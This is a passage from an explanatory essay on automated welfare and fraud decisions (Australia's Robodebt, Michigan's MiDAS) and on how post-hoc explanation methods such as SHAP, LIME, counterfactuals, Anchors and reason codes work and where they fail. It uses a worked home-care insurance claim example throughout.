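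Averaging gives the right answer for a person who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few recipients had such steady income. According to *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, in The Conversation, about 5 percent of people on Newstart, the main unemployment payment, had stable income over a financial year, as did fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments. Of the others, over 80 percent had some fortnights when their income differed from their own average by more than 200 dollars.

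A written rationale would have had to state that the rule holds if income is steady, just as a rationale for the tetracycline rule has to mention teeth. The Federal Court had in effect supplied this condition earlier, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), when it declared debts invalid if the government had relied solely on averaging and had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly income.

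Even without that condition, a mismatch might have been a fair reason to ask somebody for payslips. The scheme turned the mismatch into a debt whenever the answer was missing or insufficient, and some of the payslips dated back to 2010. LSJ, an Australian legal journal, explains that this shifted the burden of proof onto recipients. It also reports that the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, found that officials had previously used averaging fairly rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement.

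The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in July 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a verdict the prime minister repeated in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Albanese 2023).

The government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them. By the time of the 2021 settlement, it had refunded 707.9 million and promised to refund the rest. It also agreed to pay a further 112 million. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the court set that settlement aside and in June 2026 approved a larger one, with a compensation fund of 475 million. *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's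 largest-ever class action settlement approved* (SBS News, 2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share and that the total cost to the government was more than 2.4 billion.

### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. It followed branching if-then rules, which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency called logic trees, unlike the trained risk model that helped to pick out families for checks in the Dutch childcare benefits case. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the steps MiDAS followed in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020).

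1. MiDAS found a discrepancy, for example between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a worker had claimed.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with ten days to reply online or 14 on paper.
3. If no reply came in time, it recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.
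4. It sent out notices demanding the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, it went on to intercept tax refunds, and the agency then garnished wages.

An agency needs some deadline for replies, and ten days may be as good as any. A missed deadline can justify only closing the file on the information available. Silence isn't evidence of intent, however long the deadline, because people move house or overlook emails. The program had no way to find out what a claimant had intended. Stephen Geskey, who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud trees and that nobody had listened.

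The notices hid this weakness. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the claimants who sued, had not answered a questionnaire in her online account. The agency later demanded $7,095 from her, plus a $28,380 penalty. In one notice, it based the overpayment on her having left her job voluntarily on 11 January 2013, which a claimant could dispute with a letter from the employer. In the other, it merely accused her of intentionally misleading the agency or concealing information. An accurate notice would have read something like "you did not return our form, so we have concluded that you deceived us". Worded this way, the rule accurately describes the computation but is obviously a bad reason for the finding.

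The same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021) found that the questionnaire mentioned a "question of eligibility" without telling claimants what the agency suspected or why. An earlier form had given the facts behind the accusation, and a consulting firm had advised the agency to make the wording clearer, but the new form left those facts out.

The state re-examined 22,427 of the fraud findings and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 percent (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). A later, fuller review reversed 85 percent of 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 percent of 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The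 agency reported refunds of more than $20.8 million.

These percentages measure errors in the finding of fraud. The agency maintained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The difference between 85 and 44 percent suggests that investigators caught some mistakes, although the referred cases may have been different to begin with. Staff could also apply the same trees by hand, and a decision made that way had no better basis than an automatic one.

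Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency also used a form of averaging, spreading a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have worked while claiming. The agency found in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that this practice accounted for 72 percent of the reversals in one batch of reviewed cases that had involved staff. The US Department of Labor later disallowed it.

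The courts reached different results on who was liable. In 2021 the federal district court held that the questionnaires and fraud notices were inadequate and let the claims against two supervisors proceed. An appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023, FindLaw) that both supervisors were immune, because no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were unlawful when claimants could appeal before losing any money. It did not decide whether the notices were unlawful. The Michigan Supreme Court had already allowed claimants to seek damages from the state itself in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In October 2022 the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars, and a judge gave final approval 15 months later (*Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, Bridge Michigan, 2024).

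### Disclosed rules, and people who game them

Anyone who learns that a department divided a year's pay by 26 can find the mistake with pencil and paper. The home-care provider with a score of 0.87 is worse placed. Its timesheets may prove that this claim is honest, but not that anything is wrong with the model, since even a perfectly calibrated model gives some honest claims a score that high. Averaging made a definite claim about what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, so one person with a payslip could refute it, and the same argument then covered everyone with irregular income. (The home-care rule lies in between, because of its "rarely". One genuine 19-hour day doesn't refute it, but a few hundred would.)

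The real advantage of rules seems to be that a person harmed by a stated rule can show that it is wrong, if someone discloses the rule. The organisation may still ignore the objection. Australian tribunals rejected averaging in numerous cases, and the government carried on with the scheme. In Michigan, Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for 19,910 dollars. The agency took his tax refund anyway, and it took nearly ten months from the demand to find that he had been entitled to his benefits all along.

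Good evidence supports the usual argument against disclosing a rule, that people will game it once they know it. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) studied a poverty score that Colombia used to decide which households qualified for social programmes. After municipal officials learned how to compute the score, suspiciously many households scored just on the qualifying side of the cutoff, a jump that had not appeared in earlier scores.

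The risk that people will game a rule they know depends on who supplies the facts. Colombian interviewers and households could distort the answers about living conditions. A home-care provider could split an invented 19-hour day between two carers. The insurer might respond by keeping the 16-hour threshold secret and publishing only the general reason, that very long days need checking. It could also check some shorter days at random. But a benefit recipient who understood averaging could hardly have used that knowledge to hide wages the tax office already had on record.

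Secrecy about a rule is also easier to defend than secrecy about an accusation. The federal district court observed that Michigan's agency gained little, if anything, by leaving its grounds for suspicion off the questionnaire. Telling a claimant that an employer reported wages for a certain week doesn't show other people how to commit fraud, and it lets the claimant reply that the employer has the wrong week.

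## What can be learned about a single decision of a black-box model?

The Michigan agency could have stated its grounds for an accusation so that the claimant could answer it, but there are no such grounds to disclose for the model's score of 0.87 on the home-care claim. The insurer can still run the model again on altered versions of the claim and see how the score changes. The best-known post-hoc methods all do this. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work even on a model that a vendor keeps secret, provided the vendor allows enough queries.

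To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model uses only three facts about the claim. The bill is for 19 hours (H), the provider registered less than a year ago (N) and the carer's clients that day live 45 km apart (D).

### Dividing the score among the inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a feature attribution method, which gives each input a share of the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based it on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among the players.

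The method starts from the model's average score when someone knows only some of the facts. Across all claims the average is 0.10. Across claims for 19 hours it is 0.30, and so on:

| Known facts | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| H | 0.30 |
| N | 0.20 |
| D | 0.10 |
| H and N | 0.70 |
| H and D | 0.40 |
| N and D | 0.20 |
| H, N and D | 0.87 |

When the facts are revealed one at a time, the hours raise the average from 0.10 to 0.30 if they come first, a gain of 0.20, and from 0.20 to 0.87 if they come last, a gain of 0.67. Neither order is more correct, so SHAP averages the gains over all six possible orders.

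| Order | Gain from H | Gain from N | Gain from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, N, D | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| H, D, N | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| N, H, D | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| N, D, H | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| D, H, N | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| D, N, H | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Before rounding, the three averages add up to exactly 0.77, the gap between this claim's 0.87 and the overall 0.10. Shapley's formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For input i out of n inputs, the share is

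φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S is a set of inputs already known, |S| is the number of inputs in it and v(S) is the average score given those inputs. The sum runs over every set that leaves out i. The factorials work out the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For the hours, the formula becomes

φ(H) = ⅓ (0.30 − 0.10) + ⅙ (0.70 − 0.20) + ⅙ (0.40 − 0.10) + ⅓ (0.87 − 0.20) ≈ 0.42

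Lundberg and Lee show that only this division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the gap, an input that is missing from the case must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

This determines how to divide the gap, but not how to calculate the averages. Under the definition, each average covers claims that share the known facts. Software often assumes instead that the inputs are independent, keeps the 19 hours and fills in the other two facts from randomly drawn claims. It may then combine a 19-hour day with clients 300 km apart, which no carer could manage, and include the model's score for that impossible day in the average. The way developers record an input can also affect the explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*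 (2025) gives an example in which a rejected applicant's age looks important when recorded as 30, but not when recorded as "under 50".

Three inputs require eight averages, and 30 would require more than a billion, so programs estimate the shares from samples or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model. This still takes time. *A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (2026) describes a design that must respond within 50 milliseconds and therefore runs SHAP only on transactions that look suspicious.

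A reviewer who sees the SHAP values "hours +0.42, new provider +0.27, distance +0.07" learns which facts moved this score away from the average, and by how much. The values don't show which facts had a combined effect. Knowing only that the provider is new raises the average score by 0.10. Most of the remaining 0.17 comes from the combination of a new provider and long hours. Together they add 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP assigns half of that to each. A reviewer therefore can't conclude that the model adds 0.27 to the score of every claim from a new provider.

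The shares also do not show how the score would change if one fact were different. Suppose the same claim from an established provider would score 0.35. The provider's newness then changes this claim's score by 0.52, almost twice its share.

### Fitting a simple model near the claim

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) describes how a model's score responds to small changes in a case. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) base it on the assumption that a model may be too complex to summarize as a whole and still behave simply around one case. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) defend this assumption by arguing that a model with complicated behaviour around every case would probably have fitted chance patterns in its training data and would not predict new cases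 well.

For the home-care claim, the procedure would run as follows.

1. The program makes several thousand altered copies of the claim, for example with 17 hours, or with clients 60 km apart.
2. It runs the black-box model on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is here the copy's distance from the real claim and σ is a width that the user sets. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02.
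4. It fits a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a few inputs so that a person can read the result.

In LIME's linear model, each extra hour might add about 0.02 to the score, each extra 10 km about 0.03 and being new about 0.5. SHAP put the hours first because it compares 19 hours with the whole range of claims, most of them for ordinary days. LIME compares 19 hours with 18 or 20, and that difference hardly matters if the model treats every very long day as suspicious.

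The figures hold only near the claim. At 0.02 an hour, the simple model predicts that cutting the bill to 8 hours would lower the score to about 0.65, but the black-box model might give such a claim 0.15. The user must decide what counts as near, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black-box model curves sharply even around the claim. They suggest measuring how well the simple model matches the black box on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

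In their test on newsgroup messages, a model that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94 percent of messages held back from training. LIME showed that in one case the model relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism group. A reviewer who reads English can see that these words are a bad reason for the decision, whereas "new provider" is harder to judge.

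### Finding a change that would remove the flag

The provider may want to know what would have kept its claim out of review. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people affected by automated decisions what would have changed the outcome. In its example, a lender tells a refused applicant that the loan would have been approved with an annual income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. The insurer could similarly tell the provider that a bill for 15 hours, with everything else unchanged, would have scored 0.78, which is below the threshold of 0.80, and would not have been flagged.

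A program finds such statements by turning training around: it keeps the model fixed and adjusts the case. It looks for an altered claim x′ that makes

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. In this expression f(x′) is the altered claim's score, y′ is the score the program aims for and d is the distance between the altered claim and the original claim x. The program increases λ, the penalty for missing the target, until the score comes close enough.

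To calculate the distance, the program must compare hours with kilometres. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the median. Suppose this is 2 hours for the length of the day and 20 km for the distance between clients. Shortening the day from 19 hours to 15 then counts as 4/2 = 2. Suppose also that the claim would score 0.79 if the clients lived 15 km apart instead of 45. That change counts as 30/20 = 1.5, which is less than 2, so the program would report the distance between clients. Without the rescaling, it would report the hours, because 4 is smaller than 30.

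Both statements are true of the model. The distance between clients had the smallest SHAP share, yet it gives the nearest counterfactual, because the score has to fall by only 0.07 to lose its flag. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may concern something the person can't change. (The provider can hardly ask its clients to move.)

The researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. At first the search for counterfactuals produced impossible values, such as a race of 0.3. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for Black students included changing their race to white, which showed that the predictions for those students depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged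 doesn't show that race had no effect, because it describes only one way to change the result.

A counterfactual also doesn't describe causes outside the model. The provider learns that 15 hours would have passed, but not why long days count against it. If 19 was a typing error for 9, the counterfactual shows the provider which figure to correct, but if the carer really worked 19 hours, the provider could act on it only by sending a false bill.

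### Describing the model with a rule

Two further methods express the model's behaviour as if-then statements. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) look for a few conditions that are enough to keep the output the same whatever the other inputs are. Their program starts with an empty rule. It tries adding each available condition, samples altered cases that meet it and estimates how often the output stays the same. It keeps the most promising condition and repeats this until the samples give enough confidence that the output stays the same in at least 95 percent of such cases. That percentage is the rule's precision. Its coverage is the proportion of all sampled cases it applies to, and the program favours rules with higher coverage.

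Long hours and a new provider are not enough to anchor the flag on the home-care claim. The average score given these two facts is 0.70. If 95 percent of such claims scored above 0.80, the average would have to be more than 0.76. The program would therefore have to add a third condition:

if the bill is for 18 hours or more ∧ the provider registered less than a year ago ∧ the clients live more than 30 km apart then the model flags the claim

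This resembles a rule an expert might write, and a reviewer could easily misread it. The 95 percent is how often the model gives the same output for such claims, not how often they prove fraudulent. The reviewer also can't tell from the rule which other claims the model flags.

Anchors can be short when a case is clear-cut. For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, a credit score of 649 or less was enough to anchor the prediction "bad loan". For scores between 649 and 699, anchoring "good loan" also required a condition on the size of the loan. Ribeiro and colleagues note that rules for borderline cases may be longer. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the program must cut continuous quantities such as hours into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. The "18 hours" in the example may come from how someone divided up the data rather than from the model. The Institute also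 warns that the program may find no rule if the required precision is too high. The method needs many samples, so *MAnchors* (2025) stores rules from earlier cases and adapts them to new ones to save time.

LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations) gives both a rule and counterfactuals. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) generate about a thousand artificial neighbours of the case with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates cases and keeps the most suitable. They aim for half the neighbours to get the same decision as the real case and half the opposite one, so that the sample shows where the model changes its output. They then train a small decision tree on the neighbours. The path the real case follows through the tree becomes the rule, and the paths to the opposite decision that require the fewest changes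 become the counterfactuals.

In their example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks to borrow 10,000 and the model refuses. According to the rule, it refuses because the applicant is 25 or under, has no job and is asking for more than 5,000. According to the two counterfactuals, it would approve the loan if the applicant were over 25 and asked for no more than 5,000, or if the applicant had a job as a clerk and owned a car.

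The rule comes from the small tree, which may disagree with the black box. In tests, the tree gave the same decision as the black box on the case being explained 92.5 percent of the time for German credit data and 94.2 percent for data about criminal defendants. In the remaining cases, the method explained a decision that the black box had not made. An insurer could check for this by running both models on the claim before showing the rule to anyone.

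### How shares become reason codes

Lenders and fraud departments reduce lists of decimals to reason codes, short standard phrases that name the main factors behind a score. Most reviewers and customers never see the decimals. Reason codes are especially useful to US lenders, who must give reasons when they refuse credit. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes SHAP as widely used for complex credit models.

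In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe a procedure they developed at the US bank Wells Fargo. The lender picks a reference, a real or constructed applicant whom the model would approve. A program replaces the refused applicant's details with those of the reference, one at a time and in every order, and averages the effect of each replacement on the score. This is Shapley's formula with one approved profile in place of the average over all cases. The researchers chose it over LIME because the refused applicant and the reference may be too far apart for a local linear model to fit. The lender groups related details, such as several measures of credit history, and gives the groups with the largest shares as its reasons.

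Fraud departments have used reason codes since before SHAP existed. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes a component of Falcon, the card-fraud system FICO launched in 1992. The component stores statistics on past scores for each range of each input, and it explains a new score by picking the inputs whose past scores are closest to it. If it used only averages, it would name the hours first for the home-care claim, which scored 0.87, because past claims with such hours average 0.30, while those from new providers average 0.20 and those with that distance average 0.10. FICO compared the component with LIME on a sample of high-scoring cases, and the three leading reasons matched in 11 percent of them. FICO's experts preferred its own method, partly because LIME had listed declined PINs as a reason for a card with no declined PINs.

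Newer designs start from SHAP. *ChequeMark* (2026), a system for detecting fraudulent business deposits, combines SHAP shares with a test that removes one of a client's trading partners from the payment network and measures the change in the fraud probability. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) proposes a format for the suspicious activity reports that American banks send to the government. In its example, a payment of $842, the amount has the largest share, 0.31, so the program adds that the payment is 5.2 times the account's average over the past week and assigns the category "structuring/money laundering". An unfamiliar device has the second-largest share, 0.28, and gets the category "identity theft".

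The account holder may be a criminal under one of these two categories and a victim under the other. The shares don't show which is right, because they measure only how the amount and the device affected the score. The accusations come from a table in which somebody matched inputs with offences, but an investigator who reads the finished report could easily think the model had detected the offences.

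Turning shares into codes also discards information. If the insurer allows two codes per claim, the home-care examiner might see "unusual hours" and "recent registration". The examiner would not see the sizes of the shares or the distance between clients, and would not know that the two facts mattered mainly in combination.

Dropping the smaller shares can hide the fact that would have changed the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example based on the Wells Fargo procedure. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names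 late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking the facts by how much changing each one alone would change the score does not solve the problem. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if either of two facts is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either. A lender has to decide whether its reason codes should divide the score among the facts or identify which facts are worth correcting.

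The choice of reference also affects which code comes first. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant with a recent serious late payment who was using 53 percent of the available credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad group of applicants who had just passed, the late payment was the main reason for the low rating. When they compared the same applicant, under the same model, with successful applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27 percent of their credit on average, credit use became the main reason. A code for a group of inputs can also be too vague to act on, since "revolving credit" may refer to a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them.

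A reason code cannot be clearer than the input it names. In one case from *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), one of the two largest SHAP shares belonged to "autoencoder reconstruction error", which measures how badly another neural network reproduces a transaction. Telling a fraud officer that this number raised the score only explains one opaque figure with another.

### "New provider: +0.27" and the expert's text

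The written rationale for the insurer's 16-hour rule gives the examiner a reason for suspicion and something to check. An examiner who sees "Hours: +0.42" would check much the same thing, but only because they already know why 19 hours is odd. The number shows that the hours weighed heavily in this score.

"New provider: +0.27" is less useful because, as with the postcode, most examiners can't tell why being new should count as evidence of fraud. Dishonest owners may register companies, bill for a few months and close them before anyone investigates. Or new companies may have made honest mistakes with unfamiliar billing codes that investigators labeled as fraud, in which case the insurer should offer them training. The share would be 0.27 either way, because SHAP works only from the model's scores.

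The share doesn't measure how much evidence the registration date adds. For credit, Sudjianto and Burakov measure this separately by comparing the risk of default before and after someone learns a fact, given everything else in the file. If the risk rises from 10 to 20 percent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. A fact that mostly repeats the rest of the file barely changes the odds, even if its share is large. To do the same for new providers, the insurer would compare fraud rates among claims with similar hours and distances, which requires reliable findings of fraud, and these are scarce.

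The share also doesn't show whether this provider did anything wrong. Honest companies start out new too, and the home-care provider can't dispute its registration date.

*Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) ran SHAP on a model that looked for suspicious cryptocurrency transactions. The most influential inputs were the value, the year and the day of the week. The paper concludes that a list like this justifies the output statistically but doesn't describe the behaviour that should worry an investigator. FICO likewise acknowledges that its own tool and LIME show which inputs drive a score, and it treats understanding causes as a later step.

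The shares can still help the insurer find something its experts missed. No rule mentioned the combination of long hours and a new provider, but the averages show that the model relies on it heavily. Someone who knows home care could investigate the pattern and, if there is a good reason for it, write that reason down and attach it to the code. The text would be a rationale like the one on the 16-hour rule, based on what that person learned about new providers, since SHAP supplied only the number.

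## How far can explanations of a black-box model be trusted?

An examiner can't tell from reading a list such as "hours +0.42, new provider +0.27, distance +0.07" whether it describes the model well, because it looks equally precise either way. Explanation is sporadic when only some cases get a faithful, stable and usable account, and the reviewer often can't tell which ones. A post-hoc explanation may be right for one claim and wrong for the next. An expert's rationale can also be wrong, but its text is the same every time the rule fires, so one correction fixes it for every case.

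### Testing an explanation

To test faithfulness, a program usually removes facts from the case and records the new score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several versions of this test that are not equivalent. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the program removes the facts with the largest shares, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the fall when the program keeps only those facts, and it should be small. If removing a fact means averaging over the values it might have had, the average scores behind the SHAP values for the home-care claim give these results:

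| Reasons given for the 0.87 | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Hours and new provider | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The reason code "unusual hours" does well on comprehensiveness, because the score falls sharply without the hours, but badly on sufficiency, because long hours alone don't produce a high score. A vendor who reported only comprehensiveness could make a one-reason explanation look better than it is. Another version of the test checks that the shares add up to the gap between the score and the average. SHAP's formula guarantees that they do, so passing is no evidence that each share is right.

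To test stability, a program changes the case slightly, say from 19 hours to 18.9, and measures how much the explanation changes. If the leading reason changes when the score hardly does, two nearly identical providers will get different reasons. Stability is of little use without faithfulness, because a program that gave "hours" as the reason for every claim would be perfectly stable, even when the model's score depended on something else.

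There is no agreed formula for measuring how usable an explanation is. A practical test is to show it to a reviewer and ask which document or fact would confirm or refute the suspicion. With "Hours +0.42", the reviewer can check the timesheet, but "autoencoder reconstruction error" gives them nothing specific to check. The explanation must also be short enough to act on.

### What the tests have found

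Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, Kernel SHAP (which estimates SHAP values from samples) and feature ablation (which replaces one input at a time with its average and records the change in the output). They used 32 datasets arranged, like insurance claims, in rows and columns. Their main measure of faithfulness runs from −1 to 1 and is high if the inputs with large shares are the ones that change the output most when altered.

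The researchers grouped the results by model accuracy. On cases that every model had classified correctly, group averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. Individual LIME results ranged from −0.64 to 0.98. Feature ablation averaged above 0.8, but the test also works by altering inputs, which favors this method. In eight of the ten groups, LIME was less faithful on cases that every model had got wrong, where a reviewer most needs a good explanation.

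LIME's explanations were more stable than Kernel SHAP's. Among models in the second-highest accuracy group, small changes to a case moved LIME's explanations by 0.18 on average and Kernel SHAP's by 1.36. Part of this difference may be sampling error, because the researchers drew only 200 samples per explanation and the datasets had 93 inputs on average. Explanations could also be too long to use. In the most accurate group, for cases that every model had got wrong, Kernel SHAP spread importance about as widely as if 185 inputs had counted equally.

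An explanation is easier to judge if the right answer is known. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, created artificial datasets with 20 inputs, only five or six of which affected the outcome. Katakam then trained neural networks on them and checked how many of the inputs each explanation method ranked highest were truly the most important.

| How the outcome depends on the inputs | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
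| Weighted sums | 80% | 92% |
| Curves and a product | 52% | 42% |
| Mostly products of two inputs | 48% | 37% |

In the last row, picking inputs at random would have been right 30 percent of the time. Katakam, who works at the credit company Credit Karma, was proposing a rival method, which did somewhat better in that row. Some of the answers marked wrong may also have been faithful to the model. The networks had fitted their training cases perfectly, including the random errors, so they may have used some of the irrelevant inputs.

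*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) treats LIME's explanations of credit decisions as rules and applies them to other applicants. The rules predicted approval for 19.8 percent of the applicants the model had rejected in a FICO dataset, 15.7 percent in German credit data and 3.3 percent in a third set of loans. This is a harsh test, since LIME describes the model only near one case. But a loan officer who has seen a few explanations may well generalize from them in the same way.

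Failure rates also depend on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME each failed a faithfulness check 6 percent of the time on California house prices. On wine quality, SHAP failed 26 percent of the time and LIME 20 percent. An insurer therefore can't rely on a rate from another study. Even a rate measured on its own claims would be an average, which doesn't show whether the explanation of a given claim is unfaithful.

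### When two methods disagree

A reviewer who compares explanations from different methods to catch a bad one may find that the methods disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

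The researchers turned the interviewees' descriptions of disagreement into six measures. Suppose that, for the home-care claim, LIME ranks the new provider first, the distance second and the hours third, while SHAP ranks the hours first, the new provider second and the distance third. In this example, the first four measures use the top two facts on each list.

| Measure | What it calculates | SHAP and LIME on the claim |
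|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Proportion of top facts that both lists share | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | Proportion that also have the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Proportion that both lists share and that push the score the same way | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Proportion with the same position and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |
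| Pairwise rank agreement | Proportion of pairs in the same order | 1/3 |

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on data about 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs for each. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders for several defendants (a negative rank correlation). The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 inputs, and at least as much about neural networks as about a simpler model.

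In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a conflict, they chose Kernel SHAP 67 percent of the time it was an option, and another method, Gradient × Input, only 7 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it had been published, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts at work. Seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

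Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky because it hides surprises they could reveal. An examiner who expects pooled billing will prefer the list that puts the hours first, even if the model's output depended mostly on the provider's registration date.

Disagreement between SHAP and LIME doesn't prove that either list is false, because the two methods measure different things. But Krishna and colleagues suggest that the methods may disagree because each approximates a complex model badly in its own way. In FICO's comparison of its own reason codes with LIME, two of the three leading reasons matched in 53 percent of high-scoring fraud cases, though FICO sells the product it was evaluating.

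*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare reviewers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Why a share does not answer "what if?"

Some failures occur because people draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. A provider who reads "hours +0.42" will probably assume that a slightly shorter day would have scored lower. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP values can't, in general, support this inference.

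The reason is visible even in a model with a single input. Suppose the score depends only on the hours. The hours' share is then the whole gap between the score and the average.

| | Score at 18 hours | Score at 19 hours | Score at 20 hours | Average over all claims | Share of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Model B | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
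| Model C | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The hours get the same share in models A and B, but a shorter day lowers the score in A and raises it in B. Models A and C behave identically around 19 hours, but the hours get different shares because C gives higher scores to ordinary days. The share combines the model's behaviour near the claim with its behaviour far from it, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

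The theorem has four conditions.

- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the gap between the score and the average.
- It is linear. If the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, an input's share depends only on its own function.
- The input can vary around its present value, and some of the cases used for comparison lie outside the range in question.
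- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with quite different behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are.

SHAP meets the conditions on the method. Suppose someone sees only the share and has to say whether the score rises or falls with the hours. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models where it rises, and sensitivity the lowest probability over all models where it falls. Then

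sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A person who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the share guarantees nothing better than guessing.

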